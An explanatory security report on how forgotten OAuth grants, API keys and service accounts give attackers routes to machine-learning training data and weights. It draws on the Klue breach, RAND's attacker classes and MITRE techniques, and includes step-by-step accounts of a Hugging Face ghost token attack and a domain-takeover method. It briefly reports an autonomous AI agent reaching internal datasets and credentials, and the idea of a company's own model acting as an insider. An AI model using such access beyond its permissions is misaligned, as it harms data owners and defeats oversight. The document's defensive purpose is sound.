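# Inherited third-party integrations as attack routes to machine-learning systems and training data

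## What is an inherited integration?

In June 2026 intruders entered the systems of Klue, a Vancouver company that sells market-research software to sales teams, according to Huntress (2026), a security firm and Klue customer. They used a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never disabled after abandoning the prototype. They then collected the tokens that gave Klue's software access to its customers' systems and used them to copy those customers' sales records.

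An integration is a standing connection through which one organisation's software acts inside another's systems. Companies often set these up, for example when a sales team connects a note-taking tool to the customer database, or a machine-learning team connects an evaluation tool to the storage where it keeps test data. The outside company whose software has permission to act in those systems is the integration vendor. An inherited integration is one that is still active after its original owner, purpose, product or company has gone or changed hands, usually without anyone having decided to keep it.

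This matters for machine learning because the permissions are general-purpose. Permission to read the files in a cloud drive covers any training data or model weights (the numbers that training produces) stored there, along with ordinary business documents. As far as the victims have disclosed, the Klue intruders took business contacts, price quotes and support cases, but no models. Whether a similar intruder could reach models or training data depends on the kind of credential they hold and what it gives access to.

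### How an OAuth grant works

Before OAuth, a person who wanted an outside application to fetch their data generally had to give it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this caused. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could not revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them, and a break-in at any one application exposed all the data the password protected. The OAuth standard instead gives each application its own credential, which the user can limit and cancel separately.

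In *Part 2* of a series for the security vendor Astrix, Silva, Guetta and Skverer (2024) describe an invented salesman, Bob, who wants to connect a tool called NoteNinja to his company's customer database.

1. NoteNinja asks for access. It sends Bob's browser to the database provider's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Bob logs in there, so NoteNinja never sees his password. A consent screen describes in ordinary language what the tool will be able to do, and Bob approves.
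3. The provider records the approval. This record is the grant. Bob will probably not see the screen again: in Microsoft's implementation, a user who has consented once does not have to consent at later sign-ins.
4. The grant has a scope, a list of short strings that the provider defines, each of which adds a range of access. NoteNinja's scope covers Bob's notes, accounts, sales opportunities, history and profile, along with a broad entry called "api".
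5. The provider gives NoteNinja a one-time code by way of Bob's browser. NoteNinja's server exchanges the code for an access token, a string that stands for the permission and normally expires soon.
6. A refresh token often comes with it. When the access token expires, NoteNinja sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. Bob does not have to be there.
7. NoteNinja attaches the access token to each request for data. The server that holds the data checks that the token is valid and hands the data over.
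8. Revocation ends the arrangement. Bob or the provider can cancel the grant, and NoteNinja can report that it no longer needs its tokens.

(Hardt uses "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the credential that the application trades for a token, such as the one-time code in step 5. Administrators generally mean the recorded permission, and that is the sense here.)

Bob could easily miss several things in this sequence. The consent screen paraphrases the scope and can make it sound more benign than it is. NoteNinja can write to records that it only needs to read. Silva and colleagues attribute this sort of excess to providers whose scopes are too coarse, developers who want room for future features, and occasionally bad intent. The tokens in their example also have no expiry date. They write that this can have several causes, including a provider setting that should be investigated. NoteNinja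 can use its access at any time, for any purpose within the scope, even if Bob never opens the tool again.

A thief who steals the token can do the same. Silva and colleagues point out that multi-factor login and similar protections guard Bob's account but not the token, which works for whoever holds it unless the provider has tied it to a key that only the genuine application has. Refresh tokens are somewhat harder to abuse. Where the application runs on a vendor's server, Hardt's standard requires it to prove its identity with a secret before it can use a refresh token, so the vendor can disable a whole batch of stolen refresh tokens by changing that secret. This protection is weaker when the thief is inside the vendor's servers, where the secret is probably stored near the tokens. Those servers also hold the tokens of every customer. LastPass, the password-manager company, reported that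 the intruder at Klue obtained tokens that Klue held for many of its customers.

Revocation also has gaps. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), published a year after OAuth 2.0, defines the standard way for an application to give up a token. It describes revocation as a guard against the abuse of "abandoned tokens" and against valid grants that the user does not know about. Inherited integrations pose the same problem, so OAuth's designers anticipated it. But the application has to send the request, and a vendor that has dropped a product or gone out of business has little reason to do so. The customer or the provider then has to revoke the token. Even after the refresh token is revoked, an access token that contains its own proof of validity may keep working until it expires, because the server that holds the data can accept it without asking the authorization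 server.

### One user's permission or a whole organisation's

Bob granted a delegated permission, so NoteNinja acts as Bob. Mahara (2025), in *Detecting Malicious Entra OAuth Apps with LLM-Based Permission Risk Scoring*, explains that in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, such an application can do only what both its permissions and the signed-in user's privileges allow. If a data scientist connects a tool with permission to read all files, the tool can read only the files that the data scientist can open.

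An application permission has no such limit, because the application acts as itself with no user present. Microsoft's *Manage app registration permission consent* gives the example of Files.Read.All, which as an application permission lets the software read any file in the tenant, the organisation's section of Microsoft's cloud. The application gets each new access token by presenting its own secret, so it needs no refresh token. Microsoft lets only two kinds of senior administrator approve application permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which applications reach Microsoft's cloud data.

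The number of people an approval covers is separate from whom the application acts as. An administrator can approve delegated permissions for every employee at once. The tool then still acts as one employee at a time, but the employees did not choose it. Microsoft calls organisation-wide consent a sensitive operation that may give the application's publisher access to "significant portions of your organization's data". Microsoft says an administrator can instead consent for a single user, or restrict which employees may use an application that already has organisation-wide consent. Restricting employees does not narrow an application permission, because the application uses it without any employee's involvement.

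The people who approve these requests have many permissions to understand. Mahara counted 769 in Microsoft Graph and had eight open-source language models rate the risk of each. The models rated some read-only permissions as high-risk. These ratings are the models' judgements, not a record of incidents, but they seem right for training data and weights, because read access is enough to copy them.

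### Keys, signed links and service accounts

OAuth is the most orderly of the common arrangements. Many integrations use something simpler, and machine-learning systems in particular run largely on keys.

| Form of access | What it is | What limits it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth grant | A recorded permission, used through tokens | Its scope and, if delegated, the user's own privileges | Revocation, or expiry of the refresh token if the provider sets one |
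| API key | A fixed string that software sends with each request | The permissions attached to the key, sometimes those of a whole account | Someone deletes or replaces it, unless it has an expiry date |
| Signed storage link | A web address that carries its own permission to read or change stored files | The files, actions and dates written into the link | The expiry date, or withdrawal of the key that signed it |
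| Service account | An account that software uses and no person does | The roles an administrator has given it | An administrator disables it or removes its credentials |

An API key involves no consent screen. Someone creates it in a settings page and pastes it into a program, and from then on the service checks only that the key is valid, not who is using it. A signed link looks like any other web address, so people put it in documents and chat messages, and anyone who finds it can use it until it expires. A service account is an identity rather than a credential, so it can have several keys or passwords at once, and deleting one leaves the others working. The credential used to get into Klue belonged to a service account, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms.

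All of these credentials, tokens included, are secrets in the engineers' sense of the word: stored strings that open something.

### How an integration becomes inherited

An engineer may connect a tool, create a key for it, and then move to another company while the key stays in the program. Silva and colleagues write that most OAuth connections belong to a user's account and end when the company deletes that account, whereas API keys, personal access tokens and the keys that let machines log in to each other can survive their creator. Their description of OAuth connections fits Bob's delegated grant, provided that the company deletes the account and the provider acts on the deletion. They concede that providers sometimes fail to do so, and cite a flaw that Astrix found in Google's cloud. An application permission does not depend on any user's account, so the description does not apply to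 it.

Integrations can be inherited when either the customer or the vendor is sold. A firm that buys another takes over its cloud accounts and every outside tool ever connected to them, often without the people who knew why the tools were connected. When a vendor or its product is sold, the token passes to a different company from the one the customer approved, and the new owner may have different staff, security and plans for the data.

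The remaining source is abandonment, where a team drops a product or prototype but leaves its credentials working. The credential that intruders used to enter Klue is an example. *Klue hack leads to customer data breach* (Scott, 2026) relays a report that it dated from a limited pilot in 2022, about four years before the intruders used it.

A current integration, by contrast, is still used for its original purpose. Neither age nor activity determines whether an integration is inherited or current. A ten-year-old connection is current if it still does its original job under a known owner. Inherited access is often dormant, meaning that the credential still works but nobody uses it. However, a nightly data transfer that a departed engineer arranged for a cancelled project is also inherited, even though it still runs. Some cases fit neither category well. Huntress, for example, had installed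 an integration with the payment company Stripe but never used it, and the intruders' bulk export included its nearly empty records.

A single breach can involve both inherited and current access. The intruder entered Klue through an old credential, but many of the customer tokens were current. LastPass's sales and marketing teams, for example, were using the product. Klue could have blocked this route by retiring the old credential, but LastPass would still have lost its data even if it had removed every forgotten integration from its own systems, because its Klue integration was in use. An analysis of each incident therefore needs to establish both how the intruder got in and whose access they then used. A count of "integration breaches" that omits this will overstate what cleaning up old permissions can achieve.

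### Which assets are at stake, and where they sit

Machine-learning assets are scattered across a company, and often across its suppliers as well. The usual places are these.

- Model weights are large files, and companies keep them in storage buckets (cloud containers that software reaches over the network) or in a model registry, a catalogue of trained versions. Some sit in private areas of public model-sharing sites.
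- Training data sits in storage buckets and in data warehouses, which are databases built for analysis. Copies often go to outside firms that label or clean it.
- Evaluation data, the questions and answers used to test a model, tends to be smaller and to travel more. It turns up in evaluation tools, code repositories and shared drives.
- Stored prompts and traces record what users sent to a model and what came back. Agent traces, the records of what an AI agent read, wrote and ran, belong with them, and companies often keep them for later training. Logging and evaluation tools hold most of this material, and an outside vendor frequently runs the tool.
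- Training pipelines are the programs that turn data into a model. Their code is in repositories, and the automated systems that run it need secrets for the buckets and warehouses above.
- The endpoints that run a model are on the company's own cloud account or at an inference provider, a business that runs models for others and charges by use. A key to an endpoint generally lets its holder use the model but not download it.

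A sales integration will rarely have direct permission for any of these. Of the nine services that Klue's product connected to, most hold customer records or recorded calls. Google Drive, SharePoint and Slack are the ones where a machine-learning team might have left a dataset or a key to a more sensitive system. A credential's scope can therefore understate the danger, because an attacker may use it to find other credentials that open more systems.

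### Other ways to the same tokens

Attackers can also get into a company without using an integration that was left in place. They can poison a software package, so that a company installs hostile code along with a library it trusts. They can steal an employee's password and log in as that employee. In consent phishing, they persuade someone to approve a malicious application, which creates a valid grant that never had a legitimate purpose. Mahara cites a July 2025 finding by the security firm Proofpoint that campaigns of this kind, using imitation Microsoft applications, had compromised more than 3,000 accounts in about 900 organisations.

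Any of these can give the attacker the same tokens that an old integration would have, and the damage that follows may look identical, but the defences differ. Deleting forgotten keys does not stop an employee from approving a fake application, and training employees to spot fake applications would not have helped Klue, where, as Datadog Security Labs noted, the intruder needed neither phishing nor a software flaw to get in. An incident becomes an integration attack when the attacker uses access that an organisation had already given to software for a legitimate reason. It involves an inherited integration only if that reason had lapsed.

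## Why does access outlive the reason it was granted?

An OAuth grant does not record why anyone approved it. When a project ends or a product closes, the provider keeps issuing access tokens until someone revokes the grant or one of the provider's rules ends it. Those rules deal mainly with logins and idle time, and an integration can satisfy them long after anyone needs it.

### Passwords, second factors and departures

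A token works without the account's password, so changing the password may not shut out everything connected to the account, although many people expect it to. The token keeps working unless the provider has added a rule that revokes it. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* and an older edition of Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App* describe different rules for software that runs on a vendor's server.

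| Event | Google Workspace | Microsoft Entra | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chooses a new password | The refresh token ends only if its scope includes mail | It keeps working | It keeps working under the default policy |
| Nobody uses the token | It ends after six months | It ends after 90 days | It never ends by default, but many partner applications now have a 30-day limit |
| The user or an administrator revokes it | It ends | It ends | It ends |

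A tool that can read only Google Drive, where a team may keep its datasets, keeps its access when the user changes the password. Google announced a broader rule for revoking access in late 2015 but then dropped it for business customers, as Winser and Chun (2016) explain in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*. To limit disruption, Google confined the rule it adopted to mail and exempted applications from its own Marketplace and scripts written in Apps Script, its tool for automating documents. The Apps Script exemption still stands, even for scripts that read mail.

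If an administrator resets a user's password in Microsoft's Azure portal, the vendor's refresh token keeps working, whereas the same reset in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre revokes it. An administrator responding to a break-in could therefore leave a stolen token working by resetting the password in the Azure portal.

Adding a new second factor generally changes even less, because the provider checks it when a person logs in, and refreshing a token involves no login. Microsoft does not list the change among the events that revoke refresh tokens, but it can still end an access token early. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), Entra reports the change to services that support continuous access evaluation, a system for ending access before a token expires. The application then has to ask for a new access token, and Entra checks the organisation's access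 policies before issuing one.

When an employee leaves, companies often suspend the account instead of deleting it, because an administrator can reverse a suspension and still read the old mail. Nudge Security's *OAuth grants* (2023) explains that suspending a Google Workspace user does not delete that user's grants. Google's checklist for departing employees lists revoking application tokens as a separate step. It is less clear whether a vendor can use a token while the account is suspended. Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) describes a former employee's token as valid until someone revokes it, but also says an inactive account can end a token. Either way, the grant is still there if an administrator restores the account.

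Microsoft tells Entra administrators to disable the user's account and then revoke its refresh tokens with a separate command. After that, no application can obtain new tokens for the user, though an access token already in use lasts about an hour by default. An application that runs its own login session may keep it open longer, because Entra cannot end a session that another company's software issued. If a contractor logs in as a guest with an account from their own employer, the employer has to revoke the refresh tokens. None of these steps affects application permissions or service accounts.

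### Why providers let access last

Companies set up many integrations to run unattended. A backup tool copies files overnight, and a sales tool picks up new records every few minutes. If the access lapses, the copying stops, possibly without anyone noticing. Winser and Chun told developers that users expect this background activity "to continue reliably". Aaron Parecki, a longtime contributor to OAuth, similarly calls long-lasting grants "an artifact of optimizing for user experience" in Security Point Break's *The App You Forgot About Is Still Reading Your Email* (2026).

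Some vendors ask their customers to loosen limits on how long access lasts. Replit, which makes coding tools, tells administrators in its help page *Debugging Salesforce connectors* to choose the Salesforce setting that keeps a token valid until someone revokes it.

Providers are moving towards shorter-lived tokens. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* gave partners until 11 May 2026 to adopt a 30-day idle limit for any application that more than two customers use in their live systems. Docusign (2026) was still introducing that limit in August. Zendesk (2026), which makes customer-service software, now gives refresh tokens for new applications a default life of 30 days and a maximum of 90. Shopify's *Action required* ends non-expiring tokens for public applications, but not custom ones, on 1 January 2027. According to Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected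 App Securely*, refresh tokens for the default application of Salesforce's own command-line tool never expire, although the company recommends a limit of 90 days or less.

Idle limits, which end access after a period without use, are most disruptive for jobs that run only occasionally. Nintex's *Action required* (2026) warns users of its workflow software that they may have to reauthorise Salesforce connections after 30 idle days. Idle limits also leave some inherited access in place. A nightly transfer for a cancelled project never reaches the limit because each use restarts the clock, and a thief who keeps refreshing a stolen token can restart it too.

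Forcing people to log in again is stricter, but it can move standing access to another kind of account. Google lets administrators of its cloud service require a new login after as little as one hour, and the rule covers outside applications that use the general cloud permission. A long training job that ran on an employee's credentials would fail when the session ended, so Google tells developers not to use personal credentials on servers. The usual alternative is a service account, which isn't tied to a person, so its access doesn't end when a login session expires or an employee leaves.

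An application's need for unattended access does not justify giving it unlimited access. Li, Tian and Jin (2026) argue that most OAuth applications need data only at three well-defined moments, including installation. They propose routing the data through the user's device, which would control what each application receives.

Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, offers a less drastic compromise. OAuth 2.0 sets no rule for when refresh tokens expire. This draft for the OAuth working group defines one limit on how long an application may go without refreshing and another on how long the user's permission lasts, and it requires the provider to tell the application about any limits that apply. Suppose the idle limit is seven days and the user has approved ten days of access. If the application refreshes on day 7, the provider replies that both limits expire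 in three days. However often the application refreshes after that, access ends on day 10 unless the user renews it. This warning lets the application ask the user to renew before its synchronisation breaks.

A limit on the permission's total lifetime would stop the nightly transfer that an idle limit misses. It would also give someone a chance to ask whether the integration was still needed. But Watson's draft leaves the choice to providers, which could still allow indefinite access or set a ten-year limit.

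### When a vendor closes or changes hands

Microsoft ties each refresh token to a user and an application. If the application's vendor is sold, both can stay the same, so the new owner can keep using the access without asking for consent again. If the vendor closes, the grants stay in its customers' accounts, but nobody is left at the vendor to notice a theft.

Clockwise, an AI calendar assistant, shut down on 27 March 2026 after Salesforce acquired its team. Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report* describes grants to Clockwise that were still active in the accounts of dozens of employees, including four security engineers. The grants gave access to calendars and company directories. When Material published its findings in June, Clockwise had been closed for less than three months, too short for Google's six-month idle limit to take effect. Unified.to's *Why Google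 OAuth Returns* (2026) cites that limit from Google's developer documentation.

Material does not report any misuse of the Clockwise grants. To use them, an intruder would need either control of the account Clockwise used to manage its application, or the tokens and the application's secret, which might survive on an old server or in a backup.

### How a stranger can take over an abandoned identity

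A closed company also leaves behind domains, email addresses and account names. If a provider lets someone else register them, that person may get access that was meant for the company.

Applications can keep their access after their publishers disappear. Offroad, a company that sells identity security, examined applications on Google's and GitHub's marketplaces in a research project called OhAuth. Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish* reports that 206 of the applications had dead publisher domains, and that anyone could buy the domains behind 89 applications from an ordinary registrar. A buyer could set up email on the domain, ask the marketplace to reset the publisher's login and receive the reset message, which could give the buyer control of the application. The buyer would not get tokens stored on the old publisher's servers, but could probably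 collect new ones from users who opened the application again, often without a second consent screen. The article reports no case of anyone doing this.

A lapsed domain can also expose the accounts of a defunct company's former employees. In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, published by the security firm Truffle Security in January 2025, Ayrey describes buying a failed start-up's domain and using it to recreate former employees' email accounts. The old mail was gone, but "Sign in with Google" opened the employees' old accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion and Zoom, as well as personnel systems that held social security numbers. Ayrey does not describe what the ChatGPT accounts contained, but such accounts can hold stored prompts and uploaded files.

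The method works because services commonly identify a user by the email address and company domain that Google sends at login, and both look the same after the domain changes hands. Google also sends an identifier called "sub", which is meant to be unique to each user and would reveal that the account was new. Ayrey quotes an unnamed engineer at a large technology company who found that this identifier changed in about 0.04% of logins, affecting hundreds of the company's users each week. Ayrey concludes that services cannot rely on it. In Candid.Technology's *Google OAuth flaw exposes millions to data breach risk*, a Google spokesperson disagreed, saying that applications should use the identifier and that customers should close out their domains properly. Google had rejected Ayrey's report in October 2024, but it reopened the case in December, after a security conference had accepted Ayrey's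 talk, and said it was working on a fix.

Ayrey estimates that the flaw exposes more than ten million accounts, assuming over 100,000 available start-up domains, ten employees per start-up and ten services per employee. This is probably too high because it leaves out Ayrey's own figure that only half of start-ups use Google Workspace, and because services may have closed some accounts when the companies stopped paying. The demonstration covered a single domain.

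On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and run applications built on them, a stranger can obtain access before the victim arrives. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) call this a ghost token attack in *Your Space is My Zone*. The attack depends on the site letting people reuse the names of deleted accounts, and on self-validating tokens, which work for 24 hours even if the application they were made for no longer exists.

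1. The attacker finds an organisation that is on GitHub but not on Hugging Face, and registers its name on Hugging Face.
2. The attacker creates a private application under a name that the organisation seems likely to use, and requests a token for it.
3. The attacker deletes both the application and the account, which frees the names. Repeating the cycle keeps a valid token in hand.
4. The organisation registers its name and creates the application. The attacker's token opens it, even though it is private.

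If the organisation has turned on Dev Mode, a setting for editing an application remotely, this kind of access can give the attacker control of the application's code and stored secrets.

To find out whether attackers could guess the names, Gu and colleagues compared Hugging Face with GitHub. Of 8,462 organisations with at least one application on Hugging Face, 4,329 (51%) shared a name with a GitHub organisation. Application names were much harder to predict. Of those organisations' 10,548 applications, only 515 (4.9%) had exactly the same name as one of the organisation's GitHub repositories. Gu and colleagues still consider the attack feasible, since attackers can use free accounts to try repeatedly. However, the attacker cannot repeat the cycle once the organisation holds the name, so the attack works only if the organisation creates the predicted application within 24 hours of the attacker's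 last token.

Gu and colleagues tested vulnerabilities only on their own accounts and applications. Hugging Face has fixed several of the problems they reported and paid them $2,369, but they do not say whether it has fixed this one.

Deleted applications also leave web addresses behind. Hugging Face forms an application's address by joining the account name and the application name with a hyphen, so "user/space-name" and "user-space/name" produce the same address. After the owner deletes an application, a stranger with the right account name can claim its address. Any outside website that still embeds the application will then load the stranger's code. Gu and colleagues found 152 websites that embedded Hugging Face applications, nine of which were open to this takeover. Their search missed some sites, so the true number is probably higher.

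### How common is leftover access?

The OhAuth survey covered 2,890 marketplace listings, 1,595 for Google Workspace and 1,295 for GitHub. About 7% had dead publisher domains, and about 3% had domains that anyone could buy. Help Net Security reports that Google and GitHub responded to the findings, but neither treated them as a vulnerability requiring immediate action. Two weeks after Offroad told them, none of the applications had changed. Philip Shteyn, Offroad's chief technology officer, attributes the problem to marketplaces that check a publisher mainly when they approve a listing.

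A much larger number, 677 applications, requested at least one permission beyond their stated function. This problem affects current integrations as much as inherited ones. Shteyn said that about 90% of these cases on Google Workspace involved the right category of data but too much access to it. On GitHub, about 40% involved permissions that seemed unrelated to the application's purpose. Developers are not always to blame. For example, Google has no permission that lets an application edit spreadsheets without also letting it delete them.

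Offroad's total of at least 4.39 billion installs is a lower bound on the installs that marketplaces report, because they publish rounded figures such as "1M+". It is not a count of people, because one person can install many applications. It also does not show how many grants are still active, because a user may have revoked the permission or the publisher may no longer have a working token. The total does not show how many of the accounts contain training data or models either.

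Material Security, which sells a tool that finds and removes unused grants, studied 21 of its own customers, so its sample may not be typical. Of the 22,332 applications connected to those customers' Google Workspace accounts, 47.2% had no recorded use in the previous 90 days, and about a quarter had none in 180 days. Another page about the research gives 20 companies and 51.5%, so the two sources together support only "about half" for the 90-day figure.

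Material also found 1,064 applications that had past users but no current ones. Of these, 463 held permissions that Google classes as sensitive or restricted, such as full access to Drive. Material's summary describes the tokens as belonging to "users who no longer exist", but its fuller explanation includes employees who changed roles or stopped using the tool. Material also treats all the unused grants as live access. Some of the oldest probably remain listed without a working refresh token, given Google's six-month idle limit.

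## How can an old grant lead to a model or its training data?

A forgotten grant of access to a calendar is of little use to an attacker who wants model weights, unless an employee has pasted a storage key into a calendar entry. The danger depends on who obtains the grant, what they want, and which other credentials they can find by using it.

The attacker in this section starts with one working credential from an integration, such as an OAuth token, an API key or a signed storage link. They may have taken it from the vendor, found it in public code or bought it from another thief. They can make any request the credential allows and use any other credentials they find. At first they cannot log in as an employee or run programs on the company's machines.

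A thief can use a stolen refresh token to maintain access, according to MITRE's *Steal Application Access Token*, an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' methods. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1550.001 Application Access Token* adds that even the service provider may have trouble detecting the abuse, because the thief's requests can look legitimate. If a backup tool copies a whole drive every night, a thief who uses its token to do the same may not stand out.

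### How capable are the attackers?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five classes of attack that later standards work builds on. The classes describe operations rather than the groups behind them, so a skilled group's low-priority attack can fall into a low class.

| Class | Comparable effort | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
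| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, and also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public's, for years | Up to $1 billion | The top states' highest-priority operations |

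RAND pairs each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation. At SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers and reviews its vendors' security. At SL3, employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and suppliers' security must match the company's own. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

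RAND's definitions of OC1 to OC3 assume that outside attackers start with no access to the target. A stolen token gives them access, so they may get further than their skill and budget would suggest. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how attackers could steal the techniques behind AI systems, drew on a workshop of 20 experts. The experts judged that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed credentials, mainly because such attacks depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's sophistication.

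Under RAND's 2024 scoring method, which the later study adapted, a technique succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the target, even if the attacker needs several more techniques to finish. A technique can therefore succeed without making it easy for an amateur to steal a model. The 2024 scores also assume an average technology company with only SL1 security.

The 2024 framework covers the theft of weights. It leaves out training data, partly because AI companies often scrape or buy that data and so do not control it exclusively. Several newer documents widen or update the framework:

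- Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same attacker classes to research methods and list 44 attack techniques, compared with 38 in the original.
- Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turn the highest level into a draft set of specific controls. They also protect the data that goes into models, which an attacker could poison, and the outputs, which an attacker could use to imitate the model.
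- NIST (2026), the American standards agency, put a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" on the agenda of a July workshop. In the same month it published a first draft of Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines the infrastructure that trains and runs models.

### What do they want?

Extortion groups want data that a company would pay to keep private, and they can work quickly. According to RH-ISAC's *Icarus Threat Group Claims Salesforce Data Theft in Klue Supply Chain Breach* (2026), a bulletin for retail and hospitality companies, the intrusion at Klue began on 11 June. By 16 June, employees of affected companies were receiving emails that gave them 48 hours to respond. A group working at that speed will probably take whatever data the tokens let it access directly. It can threaten to publish a training set without understanding it, particularly if the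 set contains customers' personal data.

LLMjacking means stealing access to a paid or restricted language model in order to use or resell it. Resellers don't need the model's weights, so an old integration that holds one inference key is enough for them.

A competitor may gain more from the data and methods behind a model than from the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code or a short description can convey a valuable technique. An old grant to read research documents could therefore be enough for a competitor, even if it doesn't lead to a storage bucket.

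States have strong reasons to want the weights of the most advanced models. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate that generating a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with stolen weights would cost less than half a cent. These figures are old, but the gap between them shows why stealing weights is attractive. Thiergart and colleagues expect the incentive to grow as models come closer to automating AI research. But a state that can spend $1 billion on an operation has many other ways in, so deleting old grants alone would do little to stop it.

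An employee of an integration vendor may already have access to the customer's tokens. RAND groups insiders with major criminal groups in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, but by insiders it means people inside the AI company. A vendor's engineer can have similar access without going through the AI company's background checks, and the company may not know who that engineer is.

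Some attackers want to interfere with a model rather than copy it. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) list examples such as slowing a system down, flooding it with false alarms and making it less accurate. They argue that for an attacker who already has access, ordinary intrusion is often a more practical way to do this than the mathematical attacks common in academic research. An old grant may provide that access.

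AI agents can pursue any of these aims. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had reached internal datasets and service credentials, though not through an inherited integration. Agents also make RAND's classes harder to apply, because those classes rate attacks by the people, time and money they require. If an agent can read thousands of support tickets cheaply, an OC2 budget may cover a search that used to need a team. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo likewise expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more capable. Thiergart and colleagues add that a company's own AI model could act as an insider, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to that threat.

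### Reach as a graph

A directed graph can show what a stolen credential leads to. Each identity, secret and data store is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can open B. The arrows work in one direction, so a token may open a shared drive, but someone who can read the drive does not get the token unless somebody saved it there. A credential's reach is everything an attacker can open by following the arrows from it, in any number of steps.

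A consent screen shows only the access a tool receives directly. An administrator can see that the tool will read support tickets, but not that one of the tickets contains a database password. RAND describes a 2023 incident in which Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through a storage token that covered more than its creator intended. The data included backups of employees' computers, which contained passwords and keys. Each working key could give access to systems that the original token did not cover.

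Simple arrows don't show when an attacker needs two things at once, such as a refresh token and the application's secret, so a careful diagram has to mark where both are necessary. The diagram can also change during an attack. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives the example of an intruder who uses stolen Amazon cloud credentials to create a new session, which may keep working after the company deactivates the stolen ones. Revoking the first token therefore does not necessarily remove everything the attacker has gained with it.

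### Four routes to training data and weights

The most direct route is to use the token to read the data. An application with permission to read every file in a company's Microsoft tenant can read a dataset that a researcher once copied to a shared folder. RAND's list of attack techniques includes exploiting extra, less secure copies, such as a training checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) that a team forgot to delete. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, but an evaluation set or a small fine-tuned model can be far smaller.

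A longer route passes through secrets that people have left in tickets or documents:

support tool's token → tickets → storage key → training bucket

The support tool has no permission for the training bucket, but it can lead there because an engineer pasted the storage key into a ticket, perhaps while asking for help with a failed job. The intruders who took tokens from Drift, a sales-chat product, in 2025 searched customers' records for such secrets. RAND cites figures that 49% of employees save passwords in unprotected documents and 62% share them by text message or email. The habit therefore seems common, but these figures cover passwords in general and don't measure how often a company's tickets lead to training data.

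Code repositories offer another way through. A company may have connected a code-review tool or security scanner years ago and given it access to every repository:

scanner's token → repository → build system → model registry

With read access, the attacker can look for secrets that programmers left in the code. RAND cites a rate of 5.5 in every 1,000 changes submitted to GitHub. Write access is more dangerous, because the build system, which automatically tests and packages the code, may run whatever the attacker adds. Build systems often hold keys to the storage they use. Smith and Ingram describe configuration mistakes in the public build process of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, that would have let an attacker take over build machines and copy a GitHub access token. That case did not involve an old integration, but it shows how a repository's build process can expose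 secrets.

In the remaining route, the vendor itself holds a key to the customer's storage. A machine-learning team might give one to a labelling company so that it can collect images and return them with labels:

vendor's server → storage key → shared bucket

This key does not appear in the customer's list of OAuth grants, so it can keep working after an administrator cancels every grant to the vendor. If the key covers the whole bucket and the team also saves weights there, the labelling company can read the weights too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name many other vendors that may handle sensitive research, including cloud providers, contractors and collaboration services such as Slack, GitHub and Notion. Attacks through vendors long predate modern AI. According to RAND, the attackers who breached the retailer Target first compromised a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then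 used its access to Target's network.

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive weights on a network with no outside connections and physically limiting how much data can leave, which would block all of these routes to them. A company that fine-tunes models in ordinary cloud storage usually has no comparable barrier.

### The same steps in ATT&CK and ATLAS

Security teams use two catalogues from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to give such steps standard names. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current ATT&CK release, version 20, is dated 13 October and adds AI-focused techniques, among other changes. The ATLAS names below follow *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide that matches ATLAS entries to known types of attack.

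| What the attacker does | Technique |
|---|---|
| Steals the integration's token | ATT&CK T1528, Steal Application Access Token |
| Uses the token in the customer's systems | ATT&CK T1550.001, Application Access Token |
| Reads tickets, documents or code | ATT&CK T1213, Data from Information Repositories |
| Finds another key there | ATT&CK T1552, Unsecured Credentials |
| Enters another system with that key | ATT&CK T1078, Valid Accounts |
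| Copies a dataset or weights from a bucket | ATT&CK T1530, Data from Cloud Storage |
| Reconstructs a model by querying it | ATLAS AML.T0024.002, Extract ML Model |
| Runs up the victim's bill for using a model | ATLAS AML.T0034, Cost Harvesting |
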